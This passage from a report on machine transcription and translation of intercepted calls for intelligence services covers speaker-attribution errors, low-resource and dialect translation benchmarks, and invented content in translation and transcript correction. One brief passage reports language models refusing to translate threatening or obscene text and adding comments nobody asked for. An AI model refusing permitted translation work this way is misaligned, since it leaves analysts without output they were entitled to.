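| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |

If Gemini had been equally good at both versions, and its errors independent, it would have got both right about 93% of the time. Some of the drop may be due to the cloned voices, although human checkers confirmed that each one matched the intended speaker. The models were answering questions rather than writing transcripts, so the test didn't measure transcription errors directly, but it is strong evidence that they rely on plausibility. If Viktor has spent the drive talking about weapons and Boris about his children, such a model will tend to attribute the "yes, tonight" to Viktor even if Boris said it, and the error would support what the analyst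 already suspected.

Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by training their model on recordings with swapped voices and rewarding it for a correct speaker-labeled transcript as well as a correct answer. The model they started from, another variant of Qwen3-Omni, got both versions of a recording right only 8.6% of the time.

A cheaper approach is to have a text-only language model correct the speaker labels after diarization, using only the wording. This works well for mistakes at the edges of turns. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the transcript has a patient saying "pain oh much better now good", and anyone can tell without the audio that "pain" belongs to the previous question and "good" to the reply that follows.

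But on informal telephone calls, text-only correction did more harm than good. Kumar and colleagues trained a language model on one collection, Fisher, and tested it on Fisher and two others. The figures are speaker attribution gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Fisher | Callhome (English) | RT03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization by voice alone | 3.72 | 5.41 | 3.87 |
| Corrected from the text alone | 2.71 | 5.71 | 4.66 |
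| Corrected with voice confidence added | 2.12 | 4.68 | 2.34 |

In the last row, the model's input marked each word "high", "medium" or "low" to show the diarizer's confidence about the speaker. The researchers also restricted the model's output to speaker labels, so it could not alter the words.

Yin and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4.5, without special training, to correct the speaker labels in Mandarin meeting transcripts and leave the words alone. The attribution gap rose from 1.90 to 8.01 points, and the character error rate rose from 21.3% to 30.6% because the model changed the wording. A correction step can therefore add invented content to a transcript that had none.

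### Choices that reduce the risk

The most useful choice is to store the two ends of a call on separate channels at collection, before any software processes it. A telephone network already carries them as separate signals, and keeping them apart removes the need to work out which end a voice came from. It also avoids most of the trouble with overlapping speech. Published results can be pessimistic for systems that do this, since Kumar and colleagues merged the Fisher calls into a single channel for their tests. Separate channels don't help to distinguish several people at the same end, and an echo can put a faint copy of one voice on the other channel. Each channel will also be silent for much of the call, and Whisper tends to invent text during silence, so both channels need a speech detector.

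Operators can often tell the software how many speakers to expect. If they set the number to two and the call has two speakers, the software won't split one speaker into two. But if a third person takes the phone, the software has to assign that person's words to one of the other two. It is safer to fix the number only when a linguist has listened to enough of the call to be sure, and otherwise to set a range.

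The software can also leave uncertain turns unassigned. Kumar and colleagues treated a speaker score of 0.5 or lower as low confidence and one above 0.8 as high, and a service could set similar limits using its own recordings. The label "speaker uncertain" is harder to misread than "Unknown", which an analyst may take for an additional person. The standard measure gives vendors no reason to let the software leave turns unassigned, because an unassigned turn counts as missed speech and is penalized as much as a wrong guess, while a guess is sometimes right. A buyer would have to ask separately what share of assigned turns are attributed to the wrong speaker.

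Human correction can help with the rest. He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, built a system that lets users briefly point out wrong speaker labels during a meeting. It fixes the transcript and stores a sample of the voice to help identify that speaker later. With a language model simulating the users, the system cut confusion between speakers by 52.68% on the AMI meeting corpus. A linguist working on an intercept wasn't part of the conversation and may not know the voices, so the gain would probably be smaller.

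When a report depends on a particular turn, a linguist can compare the voice with longer, undisputed passages from the same call. It is better to do this before looking at the software's label, for the same reason that it is better to listen before reading a suggested transcript. A turn like "Yes, tonight" may be too short even for a linguist to identify the speaker, in which case the report should give the words without attributing them to anyone.

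## Choosing a translation system for a language or dialect

On standard tests, the best models of 2026 translate dozens of less common languages almost as well as the major ones. But those tests mostly use clean written sentences, which intercepted conversations rarely resemble.

### What makes a language hard

Translation systems learn mainly from parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, matched sentence by sentence. A low-resource language has little of it, and often the wrong kind. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), from a Meta project to translate 1,600 languages, reports that the large collections favor formal and religious writing over dialect and everyday speech. A model that learned a language largely from the Bible will probably translate "shepherd" better than "detonator". The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much training data is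 available. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Swahili has 200 million speakers and more online content than any other African language, but still lacks enough training data.

Arabic text is plentiful, but most of it is in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. People talk in dialects that differ from the standard, and from each other, in vocabulary and grammar. The dialects have no standard spelling, and people texting often use Latin letters, with digits such as 3 and 7 for sounds that English lacks. Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, raises a milder version of the problem. A system trained mostly on text from Iran should translate much of it correctly but may get Afghan words wrong. Pashto, the other main language of Afghanistan, is a separate language written in a similar script.

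A translation system can lack military vocabulary even when it covers everyday words. Uzbek military terms seem likely to be rare in training text or borrowed from Russian. The Foreign Policy Research Institute claims that Uzbek has no military terminology at all, which is hard to believe because Uzbekistan has an army. Russian has abundant text, but soldiers call a dead man a "two-hundredth" and a wounded man a "three-hundredth", so a literal translation of a casualty report gives numbers instead of deaths and injuries.

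### What a translation score measures

The best-known automatic score, BLEU, counts word sequences that the machine's output shares with a reference translation. For a single sentence, it is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor b lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The convoy will not leave the village before Friday morning."

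| Machine translation | Shared sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The convoy will leave the village before Friday morning. | 9/9, 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 | 67 |
| The trucks are staying in the village until Friday morning. | 5/10, 2/9, 0/8, 0/7 | 0 |

BLEU gives a score of 67 to the translation that reverses the meaning and zero to the correct one. Evaluators compute BLEU over whole test sets, which reduces the effect of such cases, but like word error rate it gives "not" no more weight than "the". ChrF, a related score, compares sequences of letters, so it gives partial credit for a different spelling or word ending. ChrF++ also compares short word sequences.

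Newer methods are designed to assess meaning. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and many developers now use a large language model as a judge. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares such methods with human ratings from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition on new texts. Tencent's language-model judge had an average correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings, compared with 0.75 for ChrF and 0.74 for a widely used version of COMET. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, also notes that older neural scores no longer track human judgment well.

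The judges are far from perfect. When Tencent's judge had to choose the better of two translations between English and Chinese, it agreed with expert-revised ratings in 60% of pairs. Ten professional annotators averaged 55%, and random guessing would get about 50%, so a one-point lead in a table is no reason to prefer a system. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it well below the best systems.

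### Results in 2025 and 2026

The usual test for many languages is FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikimedia sites that professional translators put into about 200 languages. Tencent divided its results into 33 languages and 64 lower-resource ones. The table shows the judge's scores, from 0 to 100, for translation between English and each group, averaged over both directions. The last column covers 20 language pairs from the 2026 WMT test.

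| System | 33-language group | 64 lower-resource languages | Gap | WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 95.1 | 95.1 | none | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 94.9 | 90.5 | 4.5 | 84.1 |
| Hy-MT3 30B (specialized) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 2.1 | 85.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 66.5 |
| Hy-MT3 1.8B (specialized) | 88.2 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 70.6 |
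| Gemma 4 E2B (small, open) | 87.8 | 64.1 | 23.7 | 60.7 |
| Tower-Plus 72B (specialized) | 80.3 | 55.8 | 24.5 | 65.6 |

GPT, Claude and the two Gemma models reasoned before answering, while the others translated directly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, but it was one of the two judges, so its lead may not be real.

The gap between high- and low-resource languages on this test has almost closed for the strongest models but is still wide for small ones. A unit that has to run its software on a laptop or an isolated network may therefore get much worse translations than published results for the best models suggest.

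The gap returns for rarer languages. Alastruey and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter translation model on an updated FLORES and on BOUQuET, a collection written from scratch that covers 275 languages. These are its ChrF++ scores for translation into English, grouped by how much training text each language has.

| Test | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 65.0 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 |
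| BOUQuET | 64.0 | 56.1 | 37.4 | 28.4 |

The two tests contain different languages, which probably explains much of the difference in the last two columns. Using Bible text, the researchers also estimated that their 8-billion-parameter model could convey in English the core meaning of most sentences from 440 of 1,560 languages. They did not test the largest commercial models, which may well do better.

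### Arabic dialects

*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested language models on Modern Standard Arabic and 15 national dialects. Most of the models translated dialect into English well, with only small differences between them. Translating from English into dialect was much harder, and many models wrote Standard Arabic instead. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports the same weakness but cautions that the automatic scores, which work better for standardized languages, may exaggerate it.

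Jon and colleagues also manually checked 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic from each of four models. Among the 400 translations, they found two that were hallucinated and one with inserted words, a combined rate of 0.75%. This is encouraging, but the test sentences were short and simple, such as "How much is the breakfast?", and the models may have seen them in training. Egyptian is also among the best-documented dialects. The rate for a long, garbled call in Libyan Arabic could be quite different.

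### Why intercepted talk is harder

FLORES began as English text, so a model that translates the Somali version into English is largely recovering the original from sentences that a translator based on it. Kocmi and colleagues avoid this by using only texts that people first wrote or spoke in the source language. In their 2025 competition, literary fiction was the easiest type of material and speech was the hardest, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts.

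Even that speech was easier than most intercepts. The organizers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. If Whisper invented text or left out punctuation, they used an older version's transcript. They then discarded about two thirds of the remaining clips by hand. An intelligence service has to work with transcripts like the ones the organizers discarded. The competition also didn't test translation into English, which American and British services mostly need.

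The 2026 competition moved somewhat closer to real use, with plans to include informal language, internet slang and stretched spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu" (WMT, 2026). Every system in the table above scored lower on it than on the 33-language group.

A model can score well on a benchmark and still make frequent errors on real-world material. Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter model scored 92.1 on translation between English and the other languages of the 33-language group. But when Tencent analyzed 5,000 of the model's translations of real-world material, 56.0% contained at least one accuracy problem and 21.2% contained an omission or addition. The new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, to about 5.5%. Tencent does not separate additions from omissions in that figure, and only the additions could be invented content.

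Field trials with cooperative speakers can also overstate how well a system will work on intercepts. *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps* (Simkins, 2025) describes US soldiers using a phone app with Angolan medical staff. They gave each other time to read each translation before going on, and either side could ask again if something looked wrong, which an analyst can't do with the people on an intercepted call.

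### The MATERIAL program

The largest public US effort in this area, IARPA's MATERIAL program, focused more on search than on polished translation. It launched in October 2017 as a 47-month program. According to IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022), an analyst would type a query in English, such as "air attack", and receive short English summaries of relevant recordings and documents in a language like Pashto. The research teams built systems for Tagalog, Swahili, Somali, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian.

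IARPA scored them with a formula that punishes false alarms heavily:

score = 1 − (share of relevant items missed) − β × (share of irrelevant items returned)

with β set at 20 and later at 40. A perfect system scores 1. McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021), in *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*, the final report of one team, give scores of 0.302 for a Swahili system and 0.193 for a Somali one. If the Somali system returned 1% of the irrelevant items and β was 20, a score of 0.193 means that it missed about 61% of the relevant ones.

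For Farsi, the team found that the translation that reads best isn't necessarily the best one to search. A neural system had a higher BLEU score than an older statistical system (23.59 versus 16.74) but a lower search score (0.227 versus 0.386). The older system copied unknown words into its output unchanged, which distracts readers but shows them where it failed. A service could reasonably search the output of one system and have analysts read the output of another.

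The team also trained a Kazakh model to accept an English search term along with the source sentence and to use the term in its translation where it fits. This makes the translation more consistent with the query when the search has found a relevant document, but it risks adding invented content when the search has returned the wrong one. The model could then write "air attack" because the analyst asked about air attacks, and the analyst would take the phrase as confirmation.

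The MATERIAL program produced usable systems and data. Intelligence Community News' *Raytheon BBN delivers IARPA MATERIAL technology* describes a tool that searches speech and text in five of the program's languages and shows English translations of the relevant phrases. McKeown and colleagues concluded that many of the languages were "not truly low resource" once the team had collected what was publicly available online. That may not be true of a dialect that people rarely write down.

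### When the language label is wrong

Translation software usually takes the source language from an earlier step or identifies it automatically. If the label is wrong, the decoder still has to produce English, so it outputs a best guess at what the text would mean in the labeled language.

Software that labels a Ukrainian message as Russian can cause mistranslations. The two languages share many words, but some similar ones have different meanings. *Nedilia* is "Sunday" in Ukrainian, whereas *nedelya* is "week" in Russian, and *chas* means "time" in Ukrainian but "hour" in Russian. A message about Sunday may therefore come out as a sensible English sentence about a week. If the speech recognizer received the same wrong label, the error may already be in the transcript, in which case a reviewer can find it only by listening to the recording.

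Dialect labels cause similar trouble. The same word can mean different things in different dialects, as with *ʿafya*, which means "good health" in much of the Arab world but "fire" in Morocco. Jon and colleagues found that language models label dialects inconsistently, with Gemma classifying noticeably more text as Lebanese than another model did. Naming the dialect clearly helps when a model writes Arabic. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the BLEU score for translation into Syrian Arabic from 4.8 to 20.8. It is less clear that naming the dialect helps a model understand Arabic. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), which tests models with exam questions in five dialects, reports no consistent benefit. When translating into English, it therefore seems safer to give only the language unless a linguist has confirmed the dialect.

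When a translation model did not support a very low-resource language, Alastruey and colleagues gave the model the code of a related or neighboring language that it did support. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where everyone knows about the substitution. An operator who does the same with an intercept should note the substitution on the translation, or the analyst will assume that the system supports the language.

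McKeown and colleagues reduced language-labeling errors in text by running three language-identification programs and taking the majority vote, or the most confident answer if all three disagreed. They also labeled individual sentences as well as whole documents, and looked for words that belong to only one language. A sentence labeled Swahili that contains a distinctively English word probably mixes the two. Messages with such a mixture, or with a split vote, are better sent to a linguist than discarded, since people who switch languages in mid-sentence may be discussing what the service wants to know.

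### Direction and third languages

Intelligence services that work in English need translation into English, which is the easier direction. Alastruey and colleagues found that models can often understand a rare language well enough to translate it into English but can't write it reliably. Failures are harder to notice when translating into English, however, because the output is still in English. A model that fails at writing a rare language may produce the wrong language altogether, which a reader has some chance of noticing.

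Services that work in languages other than English face two further problems. Translating into those languages was often harder for Alastruey and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model than translating into English. Some systems also translate by way of English, which discards distinctions that English doesn't make. Arabic and German, for example, have different words for "you" when addressing one person and several. An order translated from Arabic to English and then to German loses that information, so the second system has to guess which form to use.

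Each extra translation also adds errors. If two steps each preserve a critical detail 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the detail survives both only about 90% of the time. Names are especially vulnerable. A sample summary in IARPA's slides on MATERIAL describes a Russian "uranium 6 minesweeper robot". The robot is the Uran-6, and *uran* is also Russian for uranium. The Chinese source had translated the name as the metal, and the English version translated the Chinese correctly. An analyst searching for nuclear material would get a false lead.

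Using a third language to create training data is different from translating through one, and it can help. McKeown and colleagues had too little parallel text in Kazakh and English, so they generated more through Russian. This raised BLEU scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points. The finished model still translated Kazakh directly into English.

### General, specialized or adapted

For most languages, a leading general model is now the best starting point. It handles rare languages better than most specialized systems, and an operator can give it context, such as a list of a unit's slang. But the best general models usually run on the developer's servers, so an intelligence service can't use them for much of its secret material unless it can access them on a secure network.

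A specialized translation model can do nearly as well at a fraction of the cost if its developers trained it on the language. Alastruey and colleagues' models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. The score of Tencent's smallest model on the 64 lower-resource languages rose from 26.9 to 77.4 between versions, after the company expanded its coverage from 38 languages to 102. Tower-Plus did badly on those languages despite its 72 billion parameters. A buyer should therefore ask about a model's training data in the language before asking about its size.

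Adapting a model to a unit's own material is the obvious way to handle slang and local dialect. Alastruey and colleagues describe two methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on translated examples. Retrieval looks up similar sentences that someone has already translated and shows them to the model with each new one. Retrieval suits code words that change often, because a linguist can update the examples without retraining the model. It could also introduce invented content if the model copies a name from an old example into the new translation, so an operator should check for this.

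The best-known case of adapting a model to intercepts is Israeli. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025), a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military surveillance agency Unit 8200 had trained a large language model to understand spoken Arabic, using large volumes of Palestinians' intercepted phone conversations and text messages. The unit struggled at first and asked OpenAI, without success, to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems. After October 2023, reservists from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft supplied the expertise it lacked.

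Such data includes ordinary people talking in their own dialect over real phone lines, which public collections lack. A model can learn how people talk from the recordings alone, but linguists still have to supply correct translations for it to learn what the words mean in another language. The choice of calls also matters, because a model trained mainly on the conversations of suspected militants will be biased toward producing talk of weapons.

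No public accuracy figures exist for the Israeli model, and the military did not answer The Guardian's questions about how it keeps such systems from making inaccuracies and biases worse. In a 2025 interview that the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes, the head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps' language school said the Gaza war had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work. The remark was about technology in general, but the military responded by planning to enlist more people who work with language.

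## Translating damaged or garbled text

Most translation tests use correct sentences, but intelligence services often have to translate transcripts with wrong words, messages that break off or pages that software has partly misread. A translator can copy the damage into the English, which warns the reader. If the translator instead leaves the damaged passage out or replaces it with something plausible, the reader gets no warning.

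### From a clipped word to a smooth sentence

In an invented example, a man on a push-to-talk radio says in Russian, *Snaryady u starogo elevatora. Zaberi do utra.* He starts speaking a moment too early, so the channel cuts off his first syllable, "sna". The remaining part of the word, *ryady*, is Russian for "rows".

| Stage | Meaning or text in English |
|---|---|
| What the man says | The shells are by the old grain elevator. Pick them up before morning. |
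| Machine transcript (in Russian) | rows by the old grain elevator pick up before morning |
| Translation that copies the damage | Rows by the old grain elevator. Pick up before morning. |
| Translation that omits it | By the old grain elevator. Pick up before morning. |
| Translation that repairs it | The groceries are by the old grain elevator. Pick them up before morning. |

A linguist reading the Russian transcript would probably stop at "rows" and might think of *snaryady* at once. An analyst who sees only the last line reads about shopping and marks the message "nothing to report". The copied version is clumsy, but its odd first word gives the analyst a reason to ask for the recording.

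A model told that the speakers are soldiers might restore "shells", which would be correct here. But *zaryady* (explosive charges) and *naryady* (outfits, or work orders) also become *ryady* when they lose their first syllable. The transcript fits all three words, so "shells" would still be a guess, and a reader of the English translation could not tell that it was one.

### Detached translations

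Sometimes the English has almost nothing to do with the source. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happened in four dedicated translation models: three versions of M2M-100, which covers 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model derived from the largest of the three. They translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions, and counted detached translations and repetition loops. The table gives the percentage of translations with either failure.

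| Model | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Medium-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.20 | 2.86 | 0.25 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22 | 2.19 | 0.03 |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.35 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

For high-resource languages, the rates were close to zero. Half of the low-resource translation directions had rates below 3%, so the averages above 10% come from a few directions that failed very often. A buyer therefore needs the rate for the specific language rather than a group average. In a separate test without English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model failed on nearly half the sentences in barely supported pairs such as Romanian to Armenian.

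Translation into English failed less often than translation out of English. The smallest M2M model failed on 1.8% of sentences going into English and 6.2% going out. For medium- and high-resource languages, nearly all the failures into English were loops, which a reader would notice. Detached translations were more common in low-resource languages. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms.

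SMaLL100's translations were less detached from the source than those of models many times its size, though not necessarily better overall. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its decoder has to rely more on the encoded source because it has only three layers instead of 12.

The study also tried passing failed translations to a second model. Other M2M models often reproduced the detached failures, presumably because they were trained on the same data, while a model from a different family improved the translations considerably. A larger version of the same product is therefore a poor choice for checking a suspicious sentence.

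### Small errors in the source

Damaged text can also lead a translation system to produce output unrelated to the source. Studies by Katherine Lee and others in 2018 and by Vikas Raunak and others in 2021 found that a misspelling or a wrong capital letter could reliably cause this in the systems of the time.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether this still held for larger models. They misspelled words, inserted a common word at the start of the sentence or changed the capitalization, and translated the results from English into 31 languages. They counted a failure when a sentence that had been translated acceptably scored below 3 on a version of BLEU after the change. No model's average failure rate reached 0.3% for any group of languages. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT failed on 0.06% of sentences for low-resource languages and 0.18% for medium-resource ones. Its failures were mostly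 output in the wrong language, extra text or refusals, and the great majority disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation.

This is good evidence that minor typing errors no longer cause many collapses, but it is weak evidence about intercepts, because the researchers used only the fifth of sentences that the models translated best, and a misspelling does less damage than a missing syllable. The threshold also catches only translations that get almost nothing right. "The groceries are by the old grain elevator" would have passed easily, because it shares nearly all its words with the correct sentence.

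### How language models handle bad input

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent multilingual models and large language models handled spelling errors, abbreviations and social media text far better than earlier systems did, although none of the open language models they tested used a technique designed for this purpose. This helps most users, but a model that reads "tomorow" as "tomorrow" is guessing from context, and it can guess the same way when several words would fit the context.

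Models guess even when a person would probably give up. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes a test with instructions so garbled that one began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The models sometimes responded with requests for clarification, but they frequently produced a valid translation anyway, and some treated the instruction as a cipher to decode. The test left the source sentence and the names of the languages intact, which provided enough information to guess correctly. A garbled intercept may not, because the damage is in the source sentence itself.

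Language models can invent content when translating a language they handle poorly, much as they do with damaged text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that they often did so when translating Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Some of the English was random, some was on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and some was a translation with added content. In many cases, the output for an entire set of medical conversations was invented. The best models' strong scores on 64 lower-resource languages therefore do not extend to every language a service may encounter.

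In a few of these cases, the invented text was based on a single keyword from the source. This is particularly bad for triage. If a model recognizes only the word "attack", a search for "attack" will return its invented sentence, and the analyst will see a match that appears to make sense.

In better-supported languages, the additions can be very small. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe language model output they encountered in their work at the translation company Language Weaver. They needed a new category for translations that are fluent and largely correct but contain a couple of plausible extra words. In one example, the English source sentence referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation referred to North Korea's. If the same thing happened with an intercept about Iran, the analyst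 would get the wrong country in an otherwise accurate sentence.

Vasileva and Sim also found that models declined to translate obscene, threatening or copyrighted text, and sometimes added comments on their own choices. Intercepts contain many threats and obscenities, so an operator should test for this in advance. A refusal is better than invented text because a reader can see it, but software that searches the English translation for keywords will miss it.

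Language models therefore seem to get stuck repeating themselves less often than older systems, but their additions are harder to spot. Vasileva and Sim describe refusals based on a text's content, not its legibility. No published test appears to have given current models nonsensical source sentences and counted how often they declined to translate, copied the nonsense or turned it into something meaningful.

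### Translating from a transcript or directly from speech

Errors are easier to trace in a cascade than in direct translation from speech to English. In a cascade, a separate translator works only from the recognizer's transcript. In the grain elevator example, the saved transcript contains *ryady*, so a linguist who doubts the mention of groceries can quickly see that the translator added it. But a direct model may be able to use faint sounds that are lost in the transcript.

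*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on translation between English and major languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese. Cascades, which transcribe speech and then translate the transcript, were the most reliable overall. With background noise, however, five of the six speech language models, which take sound directly, did at least as well as the cascades. The researchers inspected the output and found that the cascades' recognizers often invented text in noise, and that the language models translating the transcripts "propagate or amplify these errors". A background of other voices cut quality scores by more than a third even for the systems that held up best.

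Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion about noise. He compared speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so differences between language models could not affect the result. In most uses, the speech models behaved like expensive cascades, and something close to a transcript appeared in their internal states. They had an advantage on clean recordings but a disadvantage of up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech. Billa compared the two designs more fairly, but Papi and colleagues tested translation specifically and covered more systems. Noise alone is therefore not a good reason to give up the transcript.

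The two designs may also fail differently. Papi and colleagues had native speakers check 60 items in each of eight language pairs. The speakers marked 10 omissions in the output of a leading speech model and 6 in that of a leading cascade. They also marked overtranslation, where the wording is more specific than the source, 12 times for the speech model and 14 times for the cascade. These numbers are too small to establish that the designs differ.

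*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports that, in a test with voice commands in noise, the direct model often worked out what the speaker wanted even when the transcript was badly wrong. But in one case it replaced "rap" with "rock", while the cascade got the word right because its transcript was correct. Getting the gist right but the exact word wrong may be acceptable when choosing music, but not when identifying a target.

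In a third design, one model writes a transcript and then translates with both the transcript and the sound available. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) tested in *Listening or Reading?* whether such a model uses the sound. They replaced part of an accurate transcript with fluent but unrelated words, so that "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". Translation quality fell almost as fast as in a cascade. By their measure, the sound accounted for only about 2% of the influence on the translation.

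Training on some corrupted transcripts raised that share to about 5%. The retrained model lost little quality even when 30% of the words were wrong, and it did slightly better on ordinary speech too. These were translations from English into six European languages, so the results may differ for a rare language. The improvement also makes checking harder, because the English may now be right where the transcript on file is wrong. Where the two disagree, a linguist has to listen to the recording before deciding which is right.

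### Language models that correct transcripts

Many systems now have a language model correct the transcript before anyone translates it. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) reports substantial gains from GPT models on West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. In some settings, the corrected text was better than the best of the speech recognizer's top five candidate transcripts. This required the model to add correct words that were in none of the five, and a model that can do that can also add wrong words. GPT-5.1 had particular difficulty deciding when to insert a word.

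Using a language model to correct a transcript without safeguards can badly damage the text. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V2 to correct transcripts of Mandarin speech and return only the corrected text, then added safeguards one at a time.

| Procedure | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% |
| One plain request to correct the text | 53.10% |
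| First ask whether the sentence contains an error | 8.19% |
| Also locate the error, consider its pronunciation, list candidates and choose | 7.05% |
| Also repeat until the model is confident | 4.89% |
| Also check the answer, and keep the original if it fails | 4.69% |

Added text accounted for most of the 53.10%. In one of the researchers' English examples, the model responded to a question about a hotel's location with "Sorry, i can't answer this question." In a call transcript, that would look like the other person's answer. Another sentence broke off after "by saying", and the model added a quotation to finish it. An intercept that ends just before an important word could lead to the same mistake.

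With all the safeguards in place, the correction helped on average. DeepSeek-V2 corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones, about one for every four it fixed. GPT-4o reduced errors by up to 21% in relative terms. Both models are old, and their successors may do better.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted repairs and damage separately, which an ordinary error rate doesn't do. Their formula is

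improvement in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / words in the reference

If a corrector repairs 20 words in a 1,000-word call and damages 15 others, the word error rate improves by half a percentage point, but the analyst has 15 errors that weren't in the original transcript.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts and those of a separate recognizer, with and without the recording. The table shows the percentage of error-free transcripts in which it introduced errors.

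| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own, with audio | Other recognizer's, text only | Other's, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, synthetic scientific speech | 31.9 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| English medical dictation | 12.8 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

The instructions differed between the versions with and without audio, and some of these breaks only changed the spelling. But others changed the meaning. Without the recording, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". It also changed "oxyconosol", the recognizer's attempt at the antifungal drug oxiconazole, to "oxycontin", an opioid. A reader would have questioned the odd spelling, but "oxycontin" looks like a real finding. The formula doesn't count this second change, because the word was wrong both before and after.

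Correction damaged unusual words most. On the synthetic Russian speech, the share of scientific terms preserved fell from 69.0% in Gemini's own transcripts to 66.1% after text-only correction, but was 69.3% when the corrector also had the audio. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) describes a related problem, in which correction pushes speech toward formal written language. This is likely to alter code words, slang and dialect too. In that study, giving the corrector phonetic information reduced errors in English and Japanese.

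Giving the corrector access to the recording is the better safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that GPT Audio made two of the three sets of transcripts worse by more than 8 percentage points even though it had the audio. The open model Voxtral rarely edited anything when it had only text, and adding the audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did. If a service uses a corrector, it should keep the original transcript and show each change beside it. Searching both the original and corrected versions is probably safest.

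### Keeping the gaps visible

Telling a model not to guess does little on its own. Gemini introduced errors into up to 31.9% of its own correct transcripts even though its instructions included "If unsure, leave the fragment unchanged." *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested a disclaimer in the prompt for models answering questions from noisy transcripts. The share of exactly correct answers changed from 65.5% to 64.8% for one model, 51.6% to 48.2% for another and 68.4% to 69.0% for a third. A stronger translator also can't recover a word that the recognizer has lost. In the same study, transcript errors hurt all the models by similar amounts, and a single wrong character could change the question.

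Fixed rules have better evidence behind them. In Fang and colleagues' test, the software kept the original text unless the model had found an error and its answer had passed a check. The same principle could apply to translation. An operator could instruct the model to translate only what is written, leave unfinished sentences unfinished, keep the original spelling of any word it can't interpret, and preserve every "unintelligible" mark. A simple program could then count the marks in the transcript and the English translation, and send the item to a linguist if the numbers differ. No published test of this combination appears to exist, so a service would have to try it on its own damaged transcripts. The program would catch a missing mark but not an invented word elsewhere in the sentence.

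The MATERIAL program offers some support for copying unknown words, since an older system that did so was worse to read but better to search. *WARDEN* (2026) goes further in transcribing and translating Wardaman, an endangered Australian language, with only six hours of training recordings. It looks up words from the transcript in a dictionary and gives the translator the closest entries, each with a character error rate that shows how well it matches. It also trains the translator on faulty transcripts. These methods help the translator recover the meaning but don't by themselves show the reader where it guessed. A service could do that by printing the error rates next to the English.

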